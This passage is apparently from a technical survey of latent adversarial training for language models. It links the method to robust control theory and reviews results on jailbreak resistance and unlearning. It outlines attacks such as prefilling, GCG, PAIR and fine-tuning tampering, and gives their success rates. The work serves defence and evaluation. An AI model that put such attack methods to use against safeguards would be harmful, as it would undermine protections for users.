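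Finally, H-infinity control adds up squared errors, while people judge a refusal by what the reply means. LAT trains on the probabilities of particular words, but a reply can open with the expected refusal and then give the dangerous instructions anyway, and two sentences with very different probabilities can refuse equally well. The perturbation has the same problem. *Same Question, Different Words* notes that limiting the perturbation's length, as LAT does, cannot keep the meaning of the prompt unchanged. Sheshadri and colleagues counted successful jailbreaks with a grader built on GPT-4o. After checking replies by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful may have failed.

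## Which internal perturbations should a model be trained against?

A claim of robustness depends on its uncertainty set, the set of errors the system is supposed to withstand. The same feedback loop can withstand an error of nearly 200 percent in one form and become unstable at 0.4 percent in another. A developer who uses LAT also chooses such a set when deciding which layers and token positions the attacker may change and by how much. There is no theory yet for choosing a set that covers the failures users will meet, so developers choose mostly by trial and error.

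### Structured and unstructured uncertainty

Control engineers represent a modelling error as an unknown block $\Delta$ in the feedback loop. If the uncertainty is unstructured, $\Delta$ may be any matrix up to a given size, so an error in one signal can affect any other. If it is structured, the engineer also restricts the form of $\Delta$, for example by assuming that each sensor's error affects only that sensor's channel. The margin is the size of the smallest permitted $\Delta$ that makes the loop unstable, so restricting the form of $\Delta$ can raise the margin but never lower it.

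Suppose a matrix $T$ gives the loop's steady response when the model is exact, turning target values into outputs. The loop breaks down when some signal can pass through $\Delta$ and $T$ and come back unchanged, because it then sustains itself without any outside input. In matrix terms, $I-T\Delta$ is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. Lall (2001), in *The structured singular value*, defines the quantity in the title as

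$$\mu(T)=\frac{1}{\min\{\|\Delta\| : \Delta \text{ has the permitted form and } I-T\Delta \text{ is singular}\}},$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the most that $\Delta$ can stretch any vector. The margin is therefore $1/\mu$.

$\mu$ is simple in two cases. If every channel has the same relative error, $\mu$ is the size of the largest eigenvalue of $T$. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it doesn't change. If $\Delta$ may be any matrix, $\mu$ is the largest singular value of $T$, the most that $T$ can stretch any vector. Lall proves that $\mu$ lies between these two values for the usual structures, in which $\Delta$ consists of separate blocks.

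The gap between them can be enormous. Recht (2026), in *Structured Uncertainties*, describes a matrix with eigenvalues of 1/2 and a largest singular value of about 250. One matrix that fits is

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1/2 & 250\\ 0 & 1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has zeros below the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, both 1/2. Its two squared singular values sum to the sum of its squared entries, 62,500.5, and the product of the singular values is its determinant, 1/4. The singular values are therefore about 250.001 and 0.001.

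Recht's favourite control system is an espresso machine, which has one control loop for water temperature and another for pressure. Let these be channels 1 and 2 of $T$, with the numbers invented for illustration. The margin then depends on which errors the engineer thinks possible:

| Permitted error | Determinant of $I-T\Delta$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The same relative error $\delta$ in both channels | $(1-\delta/2)^2$ | 2 |
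| Separate errors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, each in its own channel | $(1-\delta_1/2)(1-\delta_2/2)$ | 2 |
| Temperature leaks into pressure by $\delta$ | $1-250\delta$ | 0.004 |
| Pressure leaks into temperature by $\delta$ | $1$ | Unlimited |
| Any matrix | Depends on the matrix | About 0.004 |

A matrix is singular when its determinant is zero. A leak of 0.004 from temperature into pressure makes the determinant zero because $T$ multiplies the leak by 250, returning the signal at full strength. An engineer who tested only errors within each channel, even in both channels at once, would find nothing wrong until the errors reached 2. In *Reticulating Splines* (2026), Recht also warns that testing only independent perturbations can make an unstable system look stable.

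For larger systems $\mu$ is often hard to compute exactly, so engineers bound it by changing units. Measuring pressure in different units can make the 250 in the corner $k$ times smaller without changing the size of errors within each channel, because those errors are relative. As $k$ grows, the largest singular value falls toward 1/2, which recovers the margin of 2. The method fails for the leak because the same change of units makes the leak $k$ times larger. Unlike an engineer's measurements, the 4,096 entries of a residual stream have no physical units to start from.

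### An argument for ignoring structure

Trefethen (2007), in *Why structured eigenvalue perturbation analysis may be inappropriate for analyzing robustness*, thinks that knowing errors have a certain structure does not justify studying only errors of that kind. In Trefethen's explanation, the distance from an invertible matrix $A$ to the nearest singular matrix is useful because it equals $1/\|A^{-1}\|$, and $\|A^{-1}\|$ measures how much the solution of $Ax=b$ moves when $b$ changes. That sensitivity is the same whatever structure the errors in $A$ have. The distance cannot be useful because errors might make $A$ singular, since a random change to $A$ has zero probability of making it exactly singular.

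He suspects that the same holds for stability. A random perturbation can make a stable system unstable, but in practice people mostly want to know how strongly the system reacts to changes in its inputs. He is less sure of this step and concedes that more complicated problems may need structured analysis.

The espresso machine illustrates his point. Suppose the engineer is certain that no leak exists, so the model is exact and $\Delta=0$. An error of 0.004 in the pressure target still moves the temperature by 1. The margin of 2 correctly describes when errors within the channels would destabilise the loop, but a machine this sensitive would be useless even without such errors.

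LAT raises a question closer to Trefethen's, because its attacker adds a vector to the activations and leaves the weights alone. For perturbations small enough that the remaining layers behave almost linearly, the worst one of length $\epsilon$ moves the output by about $\epsilon$ times the largest singular value of the linear approximation. This favours letting the attacker push in every direction. But stretching the coordinates, unlike rotating them, changes $\|A^{-1}\|$. Choosing a norm for activations means deciding how far to stretch each coordinate, so Trefethen's argument doesn't determine which norm the developer should use.

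### The set that LAT uses

Casper and colleagues perturbed one layer at a time. They tried different layers of their text classifier, scaling the perturbation budget to the size of each layer's activations to make the comparison fair. Perturbing most of the early layers worked fairly well, and layer 3 of 24 worked best. For Llama 2 7B they chose layer 4 of 32. They also tried perturbing the queries, keys and values (the vectors that attention uses to move information between token positions), but perturbing the residual stream consistently worked better.

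Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers, each with its own budget, than from perturbing one, and they settled on four layers spaced evenly through the network. To remove backdoors they used layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, slightly different from the layers they used against jailbreaks. They also tested unlearning, which makes a model lose specified knowledge. One of their unlearning methods changes the activations at a chosen layer, and attacking just before that layer worked best. In the jailbreak experiments on Llama 2, they added the four-layer attack to training that already perturbed the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and the combination was the most robust on average. These results support wider sets, but they also suggest that the best layers depend on the task. In control terms, the four-layer set resembles structured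 uncertainty with four blocks, since the attacker may push in any direction at each layer but cannot move its budget from one layer to another. The analogy is inexact because the output of a block in $\Delta$ depends on the signal passing through it, while a LAT perturbation is a fixed vector.

Sheshadri and colleagues' attacker may perturb only the prompt's positions, not the reply's. A prefilling attack writes the reply's opening words so that the model continues from a harmful start. On Llama 3 8B after LAT, prefilling succeeded 6.8% of the time, more often than any of the other five attacks they tested. The next most successful was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, at 3.3%. We would expect this if training mainly protects the positions it perturbs. However, prefilling was already the strongest attack before training, at 48.8%, so the ranking alone is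 weak evidence.

Both groups limited the length of the perturbation, in most cases using the $L_2$ norm, which treats every direction in activation space alike even though activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose one entry typically varies by 10 and another by 0.1. A perturbation of length 1 is a tenth of the usual variation in the first entry but ten times the usual variation in the second, where it may produce a value the model has never computed. Casper and colleagues therefore also tried a normalised distance, which lets the attacker change each entry in proportion to its usual variation. They found no clear difference in the results.

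Sheshadri and colleagues called the plain ball "arguably unnatural" and tested a more elaborate correction on one task, making Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. They measured the directions in which activations differed between the books and rewritten, generic versions of the same text, then rescaled the attack along those directions. They gave the model a summary of the books and scored how much familiarity with the stories its answers showed. LAT with the plain ball lowered the score from the original model's 0.575 to 0.039, while rescaled LAT lowered it only to 0.119. Adding plain LAT to the unlearning method lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 1.7 percentage points, whereas adding rescaled LAT raised it by 0.8. The rescaled runs also trained low-rank adapters instead of the full weights, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the set's shape and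 how much from the adapters.

Casper and colleagues restricted the set further by clipping the perturbed activations to the range of unperturbed activations in the current batch, to keep the attacker out of irrelevant parts of the space. Clipping removes extreme individual values but still allows unusual combinations of ordinary ones. They do not seem to have measured the effect of clipping separately.

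The budget $\epsilon$ is the hardest choice to justify. Casper and colleagues trained with several values and compared the trade-offs between clean and robust performance. They concluded that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and hard to select in a principled way. Sheshadri and colleagues searched over values in every experiment and found that the results were sensitive to the layers and the budget. Such a search can only select for robustness to attacks the developer already has, but LAT is meant to protect against unknown ones.

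### The covering argument

The hope that LAT covers attacks nobody has found can be written as an inequality. Let $X$ be the prompts that people might use to obtain a harmful reply, and let $S$ be the set of activations that training protects. If $S$ contains the activations of every prompt in $X$, then

$$\max_{x\in X}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{h\in S}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(h),y\big).$$

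A model with a low loss everywhere in $S$ therefore has a low loss on every prompt in $X$. This extends the earlier argument from a ball around one prompt to a set of any shape. It holds for any network because the maximum loss over a set cannot be lower than the maximum over part of that set. Casper and colleagues make the same point when they call latent-space attacks a relaxation of input-space attacks.

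Almost none of the activations in a ball can come from a prompt, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many prompts of a given length, while the ball contains infinitely many points. Training on the unreachable activations still helps if the model behaves similarly at nearby points that prompts can produce. If it doesn't, the training may worsen ordinary performance to improve behavior in states that never occur. Critics of robust control mean this tradeoff when they call worst-case designs conservative.

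The argument also suggests how large $\epsilon$ should be. For a harmful request that the model already refuses, the ball around its activations has to reach the activations of its jailbroken versions. But the ball must not reach those of a harmless prompt that the model should answer, because training would then push the model to both refuse and answer at the same point. A workable $\epsilon$ therefore lies between the distance to the farthest jailbreak and the distance to the nearest harmless prompt. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a neighbour?" differ by one word, while a jailbreak may wrap the second question in a page of fiction. If the harmless question's activations are closer than the jailbreak's, no ball can cover the jailbreak without also covering the harmless question, and the developer needs a set of another shape. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Sheshadri and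 colleagues chose $\epsilon$ by measuring these distances.

A more basic problem is that a perturbation changes the activation vectors of a request without adding any. A ten-token request has ten vectors, but a jailbreak that surrounds it with 200 more tokens has 210, so it lies outside the ball at any radius. The inequality therefore gives no guarantee for this jailbreak, and LAT can protect against it only if the training generalises. The activations also change during training, because each update changes the layers below the perturbation too, so a ball that covered a jailbreak at the start may not cover it at the end.

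### A theorem about perturbed embeddings

The closest thing to a proof that training against internal perturbations protects a model against changes to its input comes from *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026), which analyses a simplified version of continuous adversarial training. In this method, the attacker perturbs the token embeddings of a harmful prompt and the model learns to refuse anyway, so it is LAT applied at the embedding layer.

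Their model solves small regression problems. Each prompt lists $N$ examples, pairs of an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, where the answer is a fixed linear function of the input. The function changes from one prompt to the next, so the model must infer it from the examples in order to answer a final question. An embedding matrix multiplies each input before it reaches a single attention layer. During training the attacker may move each example's embedding by up to $\epsilon$. At test time a different attacker changes the last $M$ inputs themselves, by up to $\rho$ each. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's expected worst-case error is at most

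$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1),$$

where $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them, and $\mathcal{O}$ hides constants. For a given embedding matrix, the bound falls as $\epsilon$ grows. Training against perturbed embeddings therefore lowers a bound on the damage from perturbed inputs, although the model never trained on perturbed inputs.

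The proof needs strong assumptions. The attention layer is linear, unlike those in real transformers, and the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. Training starts from weights of a special form and minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, not the loss itself. The test attacker shifts numbers by small amounts, whereas jailbreak writers swap or add whole tokens. The result is also only an upper bound, so the error may not fall when the bound does.

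The simplest case shows where the robustness comes from. Let the inputs be single numbers with variance 1, let the list of examples be long, and fix the embedding weight at $w$. Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model then gives the correct answer multiplied by about

$$\frac{1}{1+\epsilon^2/w^2}.$$

With $\epsilon=w$, the model gives half the correct answer, and with $\epsilon=3w$ it gives a tenth. As $\epsilon$ grows, the model becomes harder to manipulate because its answer depends less on the examples. In the limit it answers zero to every question, which no attacker can change, much as nobody can jailbreak a chatbot that refuses everything. The bound improves as $\epsilon$ grows because the constant $\mathcal{O}(1)$ term includes the loss of accuracy. The formula depends only on the ratio of $\epsilon$ to $w$, so a model with embeddings ten times larger would need an $\epsilon$ ten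 times larger for the same effect. A value of $\epsilon$ that works well for one model may therefore have almost no effect on another.

Fu and Wang also trained six chat models with two to eight billion weights. Training reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request, from 74.6% to 7.4% on Mistral-7B and from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama 2 7B. PAIR's success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 56.0% to 12.2%, even though PAIR rewrites the whole request. These results show that protection can carry over from embeddings to text, though Mistral-7B's ordinary answers became much worse. They do not test the theorem's main prediction, because $\epsilon$ was 0.05 in every run.

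The theorem also implies that an embedding matrix should have neither very large nor very small singular values, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread. On Llama 2, the penalty cut GCG's success rate further, to 15.6%, and barely changed the quality of ordinary answers. On Vicuna-7B, quality recovered a great deal, but GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. The runs with the penalty also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which could by itself explain some of the recovery in quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the singular values.

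### Restricting the set by meaning

A ball of perturbations includes some that change what the prompt means, and it makes little sense to train a model to give the same reply to a different request. *Same Question, Different Words* introduces Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, which instead limits how much the perturbation may change the model's loss on the correct reply.

The method looks for the longest perturbation within that limit on the loss because of an experiment on Llama 2 13B with 100 queries and ten paraphrases of each. The quality of the reply tended to fall more when the worst paraphrase was further from the original query, but the rank correlation was 0.36, so distance explains only a small part of the difference in quality. Limiting the loss is also an imperfect way to preserve meaning, because a perturbation can leave the loss unchanged without being a paraphrase.

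In safety training, limiting the loss on the correct reply would exclude the wrong perturbations. When the correct reply to a harmful request is a refusal, a perturbation that makes the model comply also makes the refusal much less probable, which raises the loss above the limit. The method would therefore discard the perturbations that LAT looks for and train on ones under which the model already refuses. The restriction does no harm for paraphrases, where the aim is steady quality. Restricting perturbations by meaning to defend against jailbreaks would require a way to test whether the request is still the same without relying on the model's reply.

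### Do internal attacks predict attacks through text?

If internal perturbations cover text attacks, a model that fails under text attacks should fail at least as badly when its internals are perturbed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to try to make it forget hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65. They measured how far each of 11 attacks raised the models' scores on a multiple-choice biology test. Five attacks changed the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by perturbing its embeddings, perturbing the activations at layer 5, deleting some of the weights, or briefly fine-tuning it in one of three ways.

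Models that were more vulnerable to perturbed activations also tended to be more vulnerable to the best prompt attack. The same was true of perturbed embeddings, deleted weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text. This correlation does not establish coverage, which requires the internal attack to do at least as much damage as the prompt. Fine-tuning on biology text came closest to coverage. The better of two such attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. In control terms, fine-tuning resembles a modelling error because it changes the system, while perturbing the activations resembles a disturbance. Fine-tuning gave the most cautious estimates, but LAT does not train against that kind of attack.

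The UK AI Security Institute then ran an attack hidden from the people building the defences. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The attack's success correlated less strongly with that of the other tampering attacks, and only deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text still predicted it clearly. This matters for LAT because perturbed activations are supposed to cover unfamiliar attacks.

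Tampering attacks did add some information. When Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the damage from a model's worst prompt attack, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 with prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when the four could include tampering. They also found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in attack success, so different attacks probably exploit some of the same weaknesses. Such overlap would help a developer who wants a small uncertainty set, but the patterns describe how models score across attacks and do not identify three directions in activation space to train against.

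All 65 models come from one base model, and versions saved from the same training run resemble one another, so they amount to fewer than 65 independent tests. Tampering results on one biology test also poorly predicted scores on a different biology test. When Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine chat models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them, they found no reliable correlation between tampering and single-prompt jailbreaks, although fine-tuning again tended to do more damage than prompts. Tampering did correlate well with Cascade, a private multi-turn attack.

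One of the eight unlearning methods added LAT to random misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, so it can be compared with RMU alone. The original Llama 3 8B scored 0.70 on the biology test, where guessing gives about 0.25. RMU alone lowered the score to 0.26, and the best tampering attack raised it to 0.57. With LAT added, the score was 0.32 before tampering and 0.64 after the best attack. LAT gave no visible protection against tampering in this comparison.

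Sheshadri and colleagues had found a benefit on another model, Zephyr-7B. Retraining unlearned models repeatedly on the same two examples of the forgotten material recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost score without LAT and 59.9% with it. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks used between 64 and 400 examples. LAT may slow the recovery of suppressed knowledge without preventing it, but the two studies also used different base models and RMU settings.

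## Does training an attacker and a model in turn reach a robust result?

Training an attacker and a model in turn does not always reach a robust result, even when a robust solution exists and the designer knows the system exactly. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) gives an example of a system whose state is a single number, in which a controller and an attacker learn in turn and end up making the system unstable. The paper also proves that a more careful order of updates succeeds. Latent adversarial training (LAT) alternates in a similar way but has no such proof, so the theorem suggests ideas to test on language models without guaranteeing that they will work.

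### Why taking turns can fail

Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, an attacker chooses one number $\delta$, and both lie between −1 and 1. The model is trained to minimise the loss $\theta\delta$, and the attacker tries to maximise it. The most robust weight is $\theta=0$, because the loss is then zero whatever the attacker does. But if each side optimises fully in turn, starting from $\theta=1$, the attacker chooses $\delta=1$, the model moves to $\theta=-1$, the attacker switches to $\delta=-1$, the model returns to $\theta=1$, and the cycle repeats forever.

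The remedy is to take small steps and let the attacker search again after each one. The worst-case loss at any $\theta$ is $|\theta|$, which has slope 1 at $\theta=0.5$. The loss $\theta\delta$ has the same slope there when $\delta$ is frozen at the attacker's best reply, $\delta=1$. Training against the frozen attacker therefore moves $\theta$ in the right direction at first, but in the wrong direction once $\theta$ passes zero. If the model moves $\theta$ by 0.1 between searches, $\theta$ reaches zero and stays within 0.1 of it.

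### A system with one number

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a second program that learns to disturb the first, and the two train in turn. Zhang, Hu and Başar applied this scheme to linear systems, where they could compute the right answer and give both sides exact gradients. Their example is

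$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t,$$

with a cost of $x_t^2+u_t^2-2.0736\,w_t^2$ at each step. In their notation, $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=1$, $R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$. The price $R_w$ on the disturbance does the job of $\gamma^2$, so $\gamma=1.44$.

The controller sets $u_t=-Kx_t$ and the attacker sets $w_t=-Lx_t$, so each side learns only one number, its gain. Each step multiplies the state by $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$, and the system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. At the equilibrium, $(K^*,L^*)=(-5.4957,\,0.8834)$, neither side can do better by changing its own gain.

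The first failure begins at $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$, where the factor is 0.63 and the system is stable. Hold $K$ there and let the attacker improve $L$. Starting from $x_0=1$, the total cost is

$$J(K,L)=\frac{1+K^2-2.0736L^2}{1-(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)^2}.$$

This is about 37 without an attacker, 51 at $L=1$ and 103 at $L=2$. It grows without limit as $L$ approaches 2.47, where the factor reaches 1, so the attacker's problem has no finite maximum. In Zhang, Hu and Başar's simulation, the attacker moved directly toward instability even with a step size of $10^{-10}$. Once the system is unstable, the cost is not well defined, so the controller cannot learn from it.

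The second failure begins at $K=-6.6$. Here the attacker's problem does have a solution, $L=-2.5606$, and gradient steps find it within 100 updates. The system is still stable, with a factor of −0.65. The controller then optimises against this fixed attacker. Its gain rises past the equilibrium value of −5.50 until the system becomes unstable at a gain near −2.92.

The controller overshoots because the cost function subtracts a term that grows with the size of the attacker's disturbance. With $L$ fixed, the disturbance grows in proportion to the state, and the cost per step is about $(K^2-12.6)x_t^2$. This turns negative once $K$ rises above −3.55, so the controller can then lower its total cost by letting the state grow. An attacker that could respond would have changed its gain long before $K$ reached that value.

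### The robust stability condition

A good starting controller must keep the system stable without an attacker, and the worst attacker must be able to add only a finite cost. Zhang, Hu and Başar call this robust stability. In symbols, every eigenvalue of $A-BK$ must have size below 1, and the equations

$$P=Q+K^\top R_uK+(A-BK)^\top\tilde P(A-BK),\qquad \tilde P=P+PC(R_w-C^\top PC)^{-1}C^\top P$$

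must have a smallest positive semidefinite solution $P$ for which $R_w-C^\top PC$ is positive definite. The last requirement is the one from the H-infinity game, with $C$ in place of $D$ and $R_w$ in place of $\gamma^2I$.

The whole condition is equivalent to $\|T(K)\|_\infty<1$, where $T(K)$ maps the disturbance, scaled by its price, to the error and control effort. For a system with one number,

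$$\|T(K)\|_\infty=\frac{|C|\sqrt{Q+R_uK^2}}{\sqrt{R_w}\,\big(1-|A-BK|\big)}.$$

| Controller gain $K$ | Factor without an attacker | $\lVert T(K)\rVert_\infty$ | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.33 | Infinite |
| −5.4957 (equilibrium) | 0.23 | 0.75 | Finite |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 0.95 | Finite |

Any $K$ between −8.22 and −3.78 stabilises the system without an attack, but only gains between about −6.66 and −4.95 satisfy the formula. A designer who tested only the undisturbed system would accept $K=-4.6$, which is outside the narrower range.

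### The double-loop algorithm

Zhang, Hu and Başar's algorithm lets the attacker finish its search before every small change to the controller:

1. Start from a gain $K_0$ that satisfies the robust stability condition.
2. Hold $K_n$ fixed. Start the attacker from a gain that leaves the system stable, such as $L=0$, and improve it until it reaches the best reply $L(K_n)$.
3. Update the controller once, by $K_{n+1}=K_n-\eta\,\nabla_KJ(K_n,L(K_n))\,\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Sigma$ measures how large the states are along the way.
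4. Return to step 2.

If $\eta\le1/(2\|R_u+B^\top\tilde PB\|)$, each new controller provably also satisfies the condition. If the attacker's step size is small enough, the attacker converges to its best reply without destabilising the system, and its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The controller converges to $K^*$ at a rate of $O(1/N)$, where $N$ is the number of controller updates.

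At $K=-6.6$, the largest permitted $\eta$ is about 0.018, and one step with this $\eta$ moves the gain to about −5.78. The attacker's best reply then changes from −2.56 to about 0.40, so it pushes in the opposite direction. The controller that was optimised fully against the old attacker was not trained against this reversed push.

The attacker does not always have to finish optimizing before the controller updates. In simulations, one attacker step per controller step worked well from a robustly stable start, and simultaneous updates often did too. But some runs with a larger, finite number of attacker steps failed even from such a start, so adding attacker steps is not a reliable fix. Zhang, Hu and Başar also repaired the bad start at $K=-4.6$ by first adjusting $K$ until $\|T(K)\|_\infty$ fell below 1, after which single alternating steps converged quickly.

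### Three hypotheses for LAT

The linear results suggest starting LAT from a model that already tolerates some perturbation of its activations. A chat model that refuses harmful requests under normal conditions resembles the controller at $K=-4.6$, which is known to work only when nobody attacks it. A developer could first train the model to change its output less under small perturbations, and then begin LAT. No published experiment appears to have compared this with starting LAT directly.

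Another way to the same end is to raise the budget $\epsilon$ gradually. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, tested this by fine-tuning six pretrained models without adversarial robustness on five image classification datasets. They either fixed the budget or kept it at zero for the early epochs and then raised it linearly. One model, a vision transformer, had to recognise types of car while an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. Raising the budget gradually instead of fixing it increased this model's accuracy from 4.9% to 86.7% on clean images and from 3.0% to 58.6% on attacked ones.

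The fixed budget did so badly because it delayed learning of the new task. On the car dataset, accuracy began to rise only around epoch 25, and across the experiments longer delays went with worse results. LAT usually strengthens a behavior the model already has, so this delay may matter less for LAT. In some easier cases, the schedule reduced robustness. On dog breeds, one model's clean accuracy rose from 61.9% to 72.7%, but its accuracy on attacked images fell from 26.9% to 24.3%.

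The double-loop algorithm also suggests solving the inner problem accurately before each small weight update. Seidman and colleagues' convergence bound for networks supports this, since part of it shrinks with more attack steps. But a strong attacker can do harm if the model is not ready for it. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilise, one program can learn to topple it faster than another can learn to balance it. In their tests on simulated robots with altered masses, controllers trained with an adversarial method called NR-MDP succeeded 46.8% of the time on the running robot HalfCheetah, compared with 66.7% for controllers trained without an adversary.

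Earlier researchers had weakened the attacker by hand or updated it less often. Zhai and colleagues instead penalised both the attacker and the agent when the disturbance affected the reward by more than a set multiple of the disturbance's size, a limit they took from H-infinity control. Their method succeeded 87.3% of the time on HalfCheetah. A version for latent adversarial training could base the attacker's strength on what the model can currently withstand, instead of using a fixed $\epsilon$, but nobody seems to have tried it.

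### How hard LAT attackers search

Recent LAT recipes fall between the double loop and full alternation:

| Work | Attack steps per cycle | Model updates per cycle | Cycles | Budget $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | 16 | 4 | 500 | 6 |
| *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* | 16 | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | 8 | 2 | 60 | 2 |

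All three use four attack steps per model update, but the attacker takes all its steps first, and the model then updates two or four times against the frozen perturbation. This is far fewer than the 100 updates per side in the linear example, and the learning rates are small, so the attack may change little between updates. A developer could check by rerunning the attacker after each update and comparing the new perturbation with the frozen one.

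An attacker's strength depends on more than its number of steps. The first and third recipes use an attacker learning rate of 0.001. If the perturbation starts at zero and each step adds the learning rate times the raw gradient, 16 steps can reach the limit of $\epsilon = 6$ only if the gradient has an average length of at least 375. With smaller gradients, $\epsilon$ would have no effect. Optimisers that rescale the gradient would move the perturbation by different amounts, so papers should report its final length as well as the budget.

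Gradient search returns only the worst perturbation it finds, so a weak attacker also makes the model look more robust than it is. In the linear example at $K=-4.6$, an attacker that stopped at $L=1$ would find a cost of 51, although the true worst case is infinite. Training can widen the gap between measured and true robustness, because it can lower the measured loss by making harmful perturbations harder to find instead of making the model more robust.

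*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), an interpretability paper that also trains against an attacker, guards against this problem in its evaluation. To save computation, training keeps one set of attack variables throughout and takes three steps per batch to improve them. This attacker might get stuck in a poor local solution, so the evaluation starts a new attacker for every batch and gives it more steps. LAT developers could do the same.

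### Keeping the training stable

Sheshadri and colleagues found that combining LAT with R2D2, a method that trains a model against adversarial strings of tokens, was unstable, and they left the cause for later work. R2D2 keeps a pool of earlier attacks and refreshes it during training, so some of its attacks target an older version of the model. Outdated attacks broke the linear example, but no experiment has tested whether they caused this instability.

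Sheshadri and colleagues name handling NaN values as one of two measures key to stable training in their other runs. Computers return NaN when a calculation has no valid numerical result. Some of these values may come from the loss, which includes the term $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful reply. This term grows without limit as the attacker pushes $p$ toward 1.

The other measure was training on harmless conversations without perturbations. For Llama 3, a penalty on drift from the original model replaced this training and generally gave better results. Drift was measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' word probabilities. The paper suggests that the penalty helps most when the harmless replies in the dataset are worse than those the model would write itself, since it preserves the model's own answers.

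Under either measure, training perturbs the model's activations only on harmful requests, so the model could learn to refuse whenever its activations look perturbed. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) prevent this by applying the KL penalty to harmless prompts with the perturbation present. The model must then refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones under the same perturbations.

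*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* uses neither harmless conversations nor a KL penalty. Training stopped after 30 cycles because the model then began to lose general ability. Early stopping can give a useful model, but the minimax problem may be far from solved at that point, so a convergence theorem would have little bearing on the result.

### Cheaper attackers

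He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that eight attack steps account for about two-thirds of LAT's computation. They tried to reduce this computation by searching for the perturbation on a smaller copy of the model and applying it to the full one. To make the copy, they scored each neuron in the feed-forward layers by its activation times the gradient of the loss, then removed the neurons with the lowest scores.

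They tested the method on language models that they had turned into text classifiers, so the results concern wrong labels and not harmful replies. For Pythia-1.4B, a small model that judged whether film reviews were positive, they measured how often GCG changed the answer after training with each attacker:

| Model used by the attacker in training | GCG success after training |
|---|---|
| Full model | 26% |
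| Without the 25% lowest-scoring neurons | 33% |
| Without the 50% lowest-scoring neurons | 89% |
| Without the 75% lowest-scoring neurons | 95% |
| Without a random 25% of neurons | 95% |

GCG succeeded 97% of the time with no defence. Removing a random quarter of the attacker's neurons therefore eliminated nearly all the benefit of training, whereas removing the lowest-scoring quarter reduced robustness only slightly and cut the computation per step by about 20%.

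He and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage from pruning. Over $k$ attack steps, let $G_s$ be how much more the full model's gradient would have improved the attack at step $s$ than the smaller copy's did. Under local smoothness assumptions, with high probability,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{k}G_s\le c\,\eta\sum_{s=1}^{k}M_s+o(k\eta),$$

where $\eta$ is the attacker's step size, $c$ is a constant, and $M_s$ is the root of the summed squares of activation times gradient over the removed neurons. This explains why the choice of neurons matters so much. But the theorem compares the cheap search with the full search, which may itself miss the worst perturbation.

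The complete method also replaces full fine-tuning with a small trained correction to the activations at one layer. Together the two changes cut the computation per step by 29.6% on average. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG attacks succeeded 15% of the time after the complete method and 2% after ordinary LAT. On Pythia, the rates were 14% after ordinary LAT, 26% with the small correction and a full attacker, and 33% with the complete method. Replacing full fine-tuning therefore reduced robustness more than using an attacker that needs less computation.

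An attacker can use even less compute by skipping the search. Chen and colleagues describe an existing method that subtracts the average activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless prompts and uses the difference as the perturbation. They object that this mostly produces plain compliance, while real jailbreaks also draw out role-play, code and replies in other languages. A model trained against this attacker could learn to resist plain compliance but still give the other kinds of harmful reply.

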